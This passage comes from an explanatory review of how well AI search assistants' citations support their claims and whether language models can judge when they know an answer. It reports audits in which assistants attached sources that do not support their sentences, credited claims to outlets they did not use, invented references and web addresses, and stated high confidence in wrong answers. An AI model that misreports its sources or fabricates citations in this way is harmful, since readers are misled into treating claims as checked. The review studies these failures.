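| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Mean | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat often cited nothing, which lowers the average share of fully supported sentences. Without YouChat, that average is 65%.

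One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The cited NASA page announced a different achievement, that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. The page is real, reputable and on the right subject, so a reader who only glanced at it would probably accept the citation.

Citations were weakest on open-ended questions. Citation recall was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essays. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model writes unsupported sentences when a search finds no page that answers the question.

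They also found that the products with the most precise citations seemed the least useful, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four products, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. The explanation is that Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the others did, and copied text almost always matches the page it came from. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were well cited but didn't answer the question. A developer could therefore raise citation precision but make the answers worse by having a model copy more.

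### Identifying an article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search products excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 1,600 queries across the eight products, and marked the responses by hand. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong.

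These are the most alarming figures in any of the audits, but they don't measure whether cited pages support an answer, because the responses made no claims about the news. An assistant ordinarily finds pages and then writes about them. Here it was given a passage and had to identify the page it came from, and some publishers had blocked the products' software from reading their sites. The task was still fair in some respects. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, and a product that couldn't find the article could have said so. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer, while Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

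The broken links are the most worrying result for ordinary use. Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 responses, sometimes even when it had named the right article. More than half of Gemini's responses also had made-up or broken addresses.

### Questions about the news

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for a study by the EBU and BBC. They used 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem with sourcing in 31% and with accuracy in 20%.

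The sourcing figure depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The category is also broad, covering claims missing from the cited page, answers with no sources, and answers that credit the wrong organisation. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the Los Angeles fires had started, it listed the key factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC.

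The broadcasters' wording may have encouraged this. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and Gemini often seems to have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Journalists noted false or uncheckable attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Users who don't ask for a particular outlet might see far fewer such attributions.

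Quotations need a stricter test than other claims. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that workers in Birmingham "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but on the BBC page it cited, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's version would have passed most tests of support as a paraphrase, but it put words in quotation marks that she didn't use.

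### Medical answers and long reports

The share of failures also depends on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions and found that 50–90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

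Whole answers look worse because a single bad claim is enough to fail one. If each claim has a probability s of being supported, and claims fail independently, the chance that all n claims in an answer have support is

P(fully supported) = sⁿ

If each claim in an answer independently has a 90% chance of being supported by its cited page, an answer with three claims has a 73% chance of being fully supported, and one with twelve has a 28% chance. A longer answer can therefore look less trustworthy even if its sentences are just as reliable. In practice, failures tend to cluster in particular answers, so the chance of full support falls less steeply than this calculation implies.

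Researchers at Salesforce and their collaborators studied people using You Chat, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and scored the products on the problems that emerged (*Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024). *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned problems of this kind into eight measures and also applied them to *deep research* modes, which run many searches and write a long report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Deep research made the products less overconfident, and some cited very thoroughly, but their reports still contained many unsupported statements and gave mostly one side of debated questions.

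*DeepTRACE* fills in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing them reveals misplaced citations. Suppose an answer lists pages A and B as sources, and one sentence cites A when only B supports it. Liu and colleagues' rules would count that sentence as unsupported. An auditor who accepts support from any listed page would pass it, although a reader who followed the link would find no support there.

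### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than two billion people. In November 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported that about one in nine claims in the overviews lacked support. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study of 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages.

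| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) |
| Sources disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page implied 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a page said it would only loop around it) |
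| Not mentioned | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows make up the 11%, but they aren't equally serious. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, in which case the overview is right but the reader can't confirm it from the links. The Artemis claim is worse because a page that Google cites contradicts it. Fifty-eight percent of the overviews had at least one claim in these rows.

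Some of the 11% is probably an artefact of the study's method. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to 5.3%. The researchers also collected some pages hours or days after the overview appeared. By then, a weather site would have changed its forecast, so a temperature that was right when Google displayed it would count as unsupported. This is the main reason only 48% of claims about climate and weather passed.

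But the test was also lenient. The typical overview cited eight pages, and a claim passed if any of them supported it. A reader might have to look through all eight to find that support.

Support was highest in health, at 95%, and politics, at 94%. These figures offer limited reassurance about subjects where mistakes can matter a lot, because the health figure comes from at most 74 overviews and over half of all the searches were about sport.

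Better sources might not solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites had little to do with whether claims had support. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page search results. Lower-ranked results accounted for most of that gap, and the top three results averaged slightly higher than the cited sites.

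A test of the same product earlier in 2026 gave a much worse result. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how the AI company Oumi, at the request of *The New York Times*, searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA and analysed 1,609 overviews. Of these, 91% gave the right answer, but the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims, and only 39% of the overviews were both right and fully supported. The failure rate for overviews is therefore 9% if they only have to be right, and 61% if their sources must also support every claim.

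The gap between Oumi's 33% and Xu and colleagues' 11% probably has several causes. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, while trending searches tend to be about events that many pages cover. Oumi also gave its judge only the page's title and address and the extract that Google's link pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied the full text. If an overview took a date from one paragraph and Google's link highlighted another, Oumi would count the date as unsupported. Oumi's method is closer to checking what a reader sees on clicking the link, while Xu and colleagues also count support the reader could find by reading the rest of the page.

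Oumi's results also show that truth and support are only loosely connected. The cited pages supported about half of the claims in the wrong overviews and failed to support nearly a third of the claims in the right ones. A product can improve on one measure without improving on the other, so tests of truth can't replace tests of citations. For example, NPR found that AI summaries above search results handled foreign propaganda worse than chatbots did, but we can't tell from that finding whose links supported their answers better.

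### References written from memory

A model can also write references without searching, and then the cited work may not exist. In November 2025, Linardon and colleagues reported in *JMIR Mental Health* that they had asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It produced 176 references, of which 35 were invented. Another 64 referred to real papers but contained errors, so 56% were wrong in some way.

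An academic reference has a predictable form: surnames, a year, a title, a journal, page numbers and often a DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. The model writes these a piece at a time, and each piece only has to be likely given what came before. Training has linked certain surnames, journals and title phrases with research on binge eating. The model can therefore produce a plausible reference without having learned that any such paper exists, and nothing in the process distinguishes a recalled reference from an invented one.

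For a famous paper, the training text repeats the exact combination of names, title and journal so often that the most likely continuation is the real reference. For an obscure one, the model is more likely to combine parts of several references. This fits Linardon and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. It also fits Smith and colleagues' finding that models write worse references on rarer topics. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* also reports differences between ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve injuries. But a single expert chose those topics, and the paper presents the pattern only as a hypothesis to test.

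Web addresses have a predictable form too. Many news sites build them from a date, a section name and a few words of the headline, so a model can use a headline to generate an address that looks right. That probably explains many of Grok 3's error pages.

Invented references can get past people with good reason to check. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that a publication on AI from the accounting firm KPMG contained many details that AI had invented. In the same article, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, warned that invented citations were becoming more common. GPTZero profits from concern about this, so its warning needs independent evidence. But KPMG published its report even though its reputation was at stake, and a reader of an assistant's answer usually has less time to check than a professional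 firm does.

Searching largely removes this kind of failure if the developer uses it well. Software can copy each address from the search results, so the model never has to write one, and can check that the page opens. For references from memory, the software would also have to compare the cited title with the one on the page, because most of the DOIs on GPT-4o's invented references led to real papers on unrelated subjects.

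A reference in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant looked anything up. A model answering from memory can describe what it recalls of the research and suggest search terms, but it shouldn't format what it recalls as a citation unless something has confirmed that the work exists.

### Can a model judge support?

Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes to assess an answer. At that speed, one person would need about 500 hours to go through Xu and colleagues' overviews once. Most researchers now use language models as judges instead, but these judges may make the same kinds of mistakes as the products they assess.

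How much their errors matter can be estimated by having people review a sample of the verdicts. If the judge flags a share F of claims as unsupported, then

true unsupported share = F × a + (1 − F) × b

where a is the share of flagged claims that really lack support, and b is the share of passed claims that really lack it. When most claims pass, even a small b adds a lot.

Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts for Xu and colleagues, 20 from each row of the table. They agreed with all 60 flags and 38 of the 40 passes, and judged the support for the other two claims to be weaker than Grok had. If those two claims had no real support, b = 0.05 and the formula gives 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 15%. If the reviewers only thought the support was vague instead of clear, the figure stays at 11%. Forty passes are too few to estimate b precisely, but the reviewers found no mistakes that exaggerated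 the problem.

Oumi checked its judge less thoroughly. People reviewed the judge's work on 25 accurate overviews and found almost no mistakes, but that sample is too small to rule out a moderate error rate. Oumi also sells tools for building such judges, so it benefits when they find problems.

Human judgements of whether a page supports a claim are also imperfect. When Liu and colleagues had three annotators assess the same 250 answers, pairs of annotators agreed at least 82% of the time, so for some kinds of judgement they may have disagreed nearly a fifth of the time. Whether a page supports "the telescope took the first direct image" is sometimes a matter of interpretation. If an audit finds a difference of two or three points between products, that difference is probably noise.

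The gap between 11% and 33% seems to come more from the judges' instructions and the text they were given than from their mistakes. Neither Grok nor Oumi's judge has a known error rate large enough to account for the gap, but giving one judge the whole page and the other a short extract could explain a good part of it.

### Have citations improved?

Here are the main results with each expressed as a rate of failure.

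| Audit | What counted as a failure | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A sentence that its own citations don't fully support | Paid annotators | 48.5% |
| CJR | An article wrongly identified from an excerpt | Researchers | Over 60% |
| EBU and BBC | An answer with a significant sourcing problem | Journalists | 31% |
| Webb | A claim that the cited extracts don't support | Oumi's model | 33% |
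| Xu and colleagues | A claim that none of the cited pages supports | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% |

Some of the fall from 48.5% in 2023 to 11% in 2026 is probably progress, but Xu and colleagues also used a different mix of questions and an easier test, in which any of the eight pages could support a claim. They also split sentences into single facts, so a sentence with one unsupported detail and three supported ones counted as one failure in four, while Liu and colleagues would have failed the whole sentence.

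Comparisons within a single audit are more informative than comparisons between audits. The BBC evaluated 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%. The number of answers without a direct link to any source fell from 25 to one. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems hardly changed, at 47%. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so access to better products can't explain the improvement.

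Oumi's comparison found the opposite. On the 158 questions for which it had overviews from both periods, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share that were right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. A fall that large on 158 questions is unlikely to be pure chance, although the questions weren't a random sample, because Oumi kept only those whose links it could match to text on the page. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify rose from 37% to 56%, but in Oumi's published breakdown those are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%.

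Support may have fallen because a stronger model knows more and adds correct details from memory that the cited extracts don't contain. This would raise accuracy while lowering support. Oumi's data doesn't confirm this explanation, and longer answers or changes in how Google attaches links could also explain the fall.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other. That addresses the errors but not the representativeness, and it concerns accuracy rather than whether the cited pages support the answer. The news audits may also be unrepresentative. In the EBU and BBC's audit, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers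 about whether Trump was starting a trade war, so a different selection of questions would have changed the overall rate. These audits can show that a failure still happens, but not how often a typical user encounters it.

All of these studies also describe products that have since changed. The most recent, from spring 2026, predates the models that assistants now run on. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 figures. Links to nonexistent pages have probably become less of a problem in products that search, and support for individual claims has probably improved since 2023, though not steadily and by an unknown amount. The latest models give correct answers more often, but an assistant running one can't assume from this that its citations are sound.

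The failures also affect when a search is worthwhile. In the formula for the search decision, v was the value of a source the reader can check. A link only has that value if the page supports the claim, and a link that doesn't may do harm by making the claim look checked. If g is the benefit of a good link, h is the harm of a bad one and s is the chance of support, then

v = s × g − (1 − s) × h

Suppose the assistant would get a stable fact right equally often from memory or after a search. Searching is then worthwhile only if v is greater than c. Let c = 1, g = 2 and h = 2. With Xu and colleagues' rate of support, s = 0.89 and v = 1.56, so the assistant should search for the sake of the link. With Oumi's rate, s = 0.67 and v = 0.68, so it should answer from memory. The values of g and h are invented, and s would be higher than either figure for an easy fact such as the capital of France.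 A developer can raise s by having the software compare each sentence with the page and attach a link only when the page supports the sentence.

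## Can a model tell when it knows the answer?

To apply the formula for the search decision, an assistant has to estimate p_memory, its chance of being right without looking anything up. Models hold quite a lot of information about which questions they can answer, but it is hard to get them to give an estimate that reflects this information, and then to act on it.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it answers ten questions with 90% confidence and another ten with 50% confidence, it should get about nine of the first group and five of the second right.

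| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +20 points |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −20 points |

When the model says 90% it is overconfident by 20 points, and when it says 50% it is underconfident by the same amount. Its average confidence is 70% and it gets 70% right, so the averages alone make it look perfect. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by grouping answers with similar confidence and ignoring the sign of each gap:

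ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 points.

Another common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared error that Lee and colleagues used to score forecasts. Here the forecast is the model's confidence that its answer is right, and lower scores are better. The ten answers at 90% confidence, seven of them right, score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. If the model's confidence had been 70% each time, they would have scored 0.21.

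But a model that assigned 70% confidence to all 20 answers would be no help in deciding which ones to look up, even though its ECE would be zero. To be useful for that, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the table scores 0.5.

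For a search decision, a low AUROC is worse than a high ECE. If a model is always 20 points too confident, the developer can subtract 20 points, but no adjustment will help if the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

### Four signals

*Token probabilities* are the most direct signal. A model computes a probability for every token that could come next, so the probability of the answer it picks is a kind of confidence. This works well when the answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test. In ordinary text, the probability is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington", so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be worded in many ways.

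*Agreement between repeated samples* avoids that problem if the software can recognise when answers mean the same thing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Answers this scattered are a clear sign of guessing. But each sample costs money, and Ning and colleagues found that producing two used up most of what the skipped searches saved.

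*Stated confidence* is the easiest signal to get, because the developer only has to ask for a number, and this works with any model. However, the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may depend on how the prompt is worded.

Wu and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input a network's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a question) and predicts whether the answer will be right. Training a probe requires access to the network's internals and a large set of questions with known answers.

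These signals can disagree within a single model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then alters its activations so that its stated confidence matches that estimate. This gave a much lower calibration error than the confidence the model stated without the change. Some overconfidence therefore seems to come from how the model reports its confidence, since its internal estimate is more accurate than what it states.

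### The 2022 experiments

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them not trained as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made its accuracy and calibration worse, because the model was biased against that option.

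For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On questions with short answers, the model judged better if it first saw five of its own attempts. This method combines token probabilities with repeated sampling.

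In the experiment closest to a search decision, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The model answered each training question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the target for its prediction. They trained one version on trivia only and another on the first four tasks below.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
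|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia did well on new trivia questions but little better than chance on story completion and school maths. A developer who trains a probe on quiz questions therefore can't assume it will work on questions about boilers or tenancy law.

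The prediction may also depend more on how hard a question is for models in general than on what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data. Model A gave itself an average 46% chance of being right on questions that only it could answer, and 41% on questions that only model B could answer. So A showed some self-knowledge, but not much. General difficulty is still useful for deciding when to search, though a model that relies on it will search unnecessarily when it happens to know something obscure.

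Training a model to be an assistant seems to damage its calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback gave token probabilities that were far too extreme, although flattening them all by the same factor largely fixed this on three tests. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

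### Newer models

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% each time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

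Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

A low Brier score doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, and stating 82.7% confidence every time would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence was informative. The best models also gave about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which suggests that they can recognise a question nobody could answer from memory, though that is easier than recognising a fact they have half learned.

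A model's stated confidence can look reliable simply because the test is easy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol seems almost perfectly calibrated here, and Fable 5 seems too cautious. But Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same confidence as GPT-5.6 Sol and was wrong five times as often. In a harder test of finding facts in a folder of financial documents, Sánchez reports that confidence was the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so an assistant couldn't use it to decide whether to search.

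Overconfidence is worst at the limit of what a model can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. The model had little to go on because nobody had solved these problems before, and recalling a birthplace is a very different task. The result is still a reason not to rely on a capable model's own estimate of what it can do.

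Another way to test self-knowledge is to see whether models decline questions they can't answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a set of hard factual questions from various industries and academic fields. Its main score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In recent results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54.

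A model can give fewer false answers without knowing more, simply by declining more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma of 59%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Among the small models in *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. If declining triggered a search, Qwen3-8B would search too often and Llama 3 8B too rarely.

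### Recognising a name

One cause of these errors is that a model can recognise the subject of a question without knowing the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept. These features seem to be active by default whenever the model replies as an assistant. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the features stayed active and the model replied that it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

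The researchers checked this explanation by switching on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known.

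This is only part of the explanation. The researchers often had to strengthen features well beyond their normal level to change an answer, and switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old, small model. But the misfire resembles the weakness of Mallen and colleagues' popularity rule, which treated a famous subject as a reason not to search. In both cases, the riskiest questions are obscure ones about famous people.

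### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have been rewarding models for guessing. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it didn't learn in its initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that answer.

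Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a test gives no credit for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

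They propose telling the model that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because mistakes cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 in its list of examples, which seems to be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, an answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 70%, it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should say "I don't know". Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as in the AA-Omniscience calculation above, is the same rule with t = 0.5.

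The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure its effect. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline to answer about half the questions in *KGHaluBench*, so something in their training must counteract that incentive.

The same scoring matters when a developer trains a model to search. In the table below, the gain is how much searching raises the expected score, before subtracting the penalty for the search. The model says "I don't know" whenever that scores better than answering.

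| Chance of being right from memory | Chance after a search | Gain if mistakes cost 0 | Gain if mistakes cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 96% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

If mistakes carry no penalty, a search that raises the model's chance of being right from 30% to 60% looks almost as valuable as one that raises it from 60% to 95%. At 60%, the model will answer even though it is wrong 40% of the time. With a penalty of 3, the search from 30% to 60% is worthless, because the model should say "I don't know" at both levels. The search from 60% to 95% becomes more than twice as valuable as it was without the penalty.

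The 60% in the middle row could also be an average. Perhaps half of such searches find a good page and raise the chance to 95%, while the other half find nothing useful and leave it at 25%. A model that can distinguish these cases should answer after the good searches and decline after the bad ones, which makes searching worth 0.4 points. So the ability to judge whether it knows the answer matters after a search as well as before it. Kalai and colleagues point out that awarding points only for right answers still rewards guessing whenever a search fails.

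### Confidence after a search

Searching can make a model more confident even when the search doesn't help. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B from memory, with a search tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. They compared its average stated confidence across the three conditions on the questions it got wrong every time.

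| Test | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries, with search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Multi-step questions, with search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| 2024 competition maths, with code | 97% | 92% | 87% |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because code can visibly fail. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the results tend to share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The model may become more confident simply because it has searched.

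The model is tiny by current standards, and even the larger ones in the paper's other experiments have only 4 or 7 billion parameters. Search also raised its accuracy on the Google queries from 16% to 43% after training. When Xuan and colleagues added a reward for accurate confidence, calibration improved with little or no loss of accuracy, so the overconfidence isn't inevitable.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. Lee and colleagues cite this finding to help explain why search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date they tested. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were best after four to seven searches and worse than the market's after 13 or more. But a model probably searches more when a question is harder, and they didn't test whether the model had become overconfident.

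A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly may respond to evidence more sensibly. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and their probe predicted an 18% chance of a correct answer. When they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%. With maths problems, hints copied from unrelated problems lowered the prediction, as they should, although misleading hints made it somewhat less accurate. An assistant could use such a probe after each search to check whether it has enough information to answer.

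### Judging a source useless and querying it anyway

Even a correct judgement helps only if the model acts on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that each required two facts to answer. The models could search a small collection of paragraphs and take up to eight actions. In some runs, the researchers broke the search tool so that it returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. After each result, they asked the model whether the result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that the question didn't affect the original run.

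The models judged the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models chose to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of the 284 questions on which it reached that point. When the software forced it to answer all 284, it got 114 (40%) right from memory.

Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the models how likely they were to succeed if they answered now or if they carried on. Llama 3.1 8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. A mistaken belief that more searching would help therefore can't fully explain why it kept going.

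Instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. When Qwen3-8B was told it could answer from memory, it often answered before a tool that was about to recover had returned anything real. When the prompt set a limit of eight or 16 actions, the smaller models tended to wait until the last one to answer. A rule in the surrounding software worked for every model. After five useless results in a row, the model was allowed only to answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across working and broken tools from 50% to 60%.

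The basic prompt didn't mention that models could answer from memory, and a real search engine rarely fails so completely. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested, partly used its own judgements to decide when to stop without being told to, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

### Using self-knowledge to decide

For stable facts, a model's stated confidence can be a good guide to when to search, provided that the developer first measures how often the model is right at each confidence level. With the earlier values of L = 10, c = 1 and v = 0, and a 95% chance of being right after a search, searching is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right from memory is below 85%. If a model's stated confidence is 98% for every question, no cut-off can identify the questions it should look up. Another model might be right 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 98%, and 60% of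 the time when it is 90%. It is overconfident in both cases, but a developer who has measured this can have it search whenever its stated confidence is below 95%. The developer has to set the cut-off using questions like the ones users ask, and measure it again for each new model.

None of the four signals can show that a fact has changed since the model was trained. When asked who the Pope is, a model trained while Francis was Pope gives his name a high token probability and repeats it in every sample, and a probe trained on questions from the same period will probably also indicate high confidence. So a developer should apply the rules about changing facts and serious harm first, and use confidence only for the questions those rules don't send to search.

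The assistant also has to judge from the results whether a search has worked, and for now its developer should probably set the stopping rule in software. If the searches fail, the assistant can still answer from memory, as Claude Haiku 4.5 could have done 114 times, but it should tell the reader that it did so and that its searches found no support.

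## Can a model be trained to search only when it needs to?

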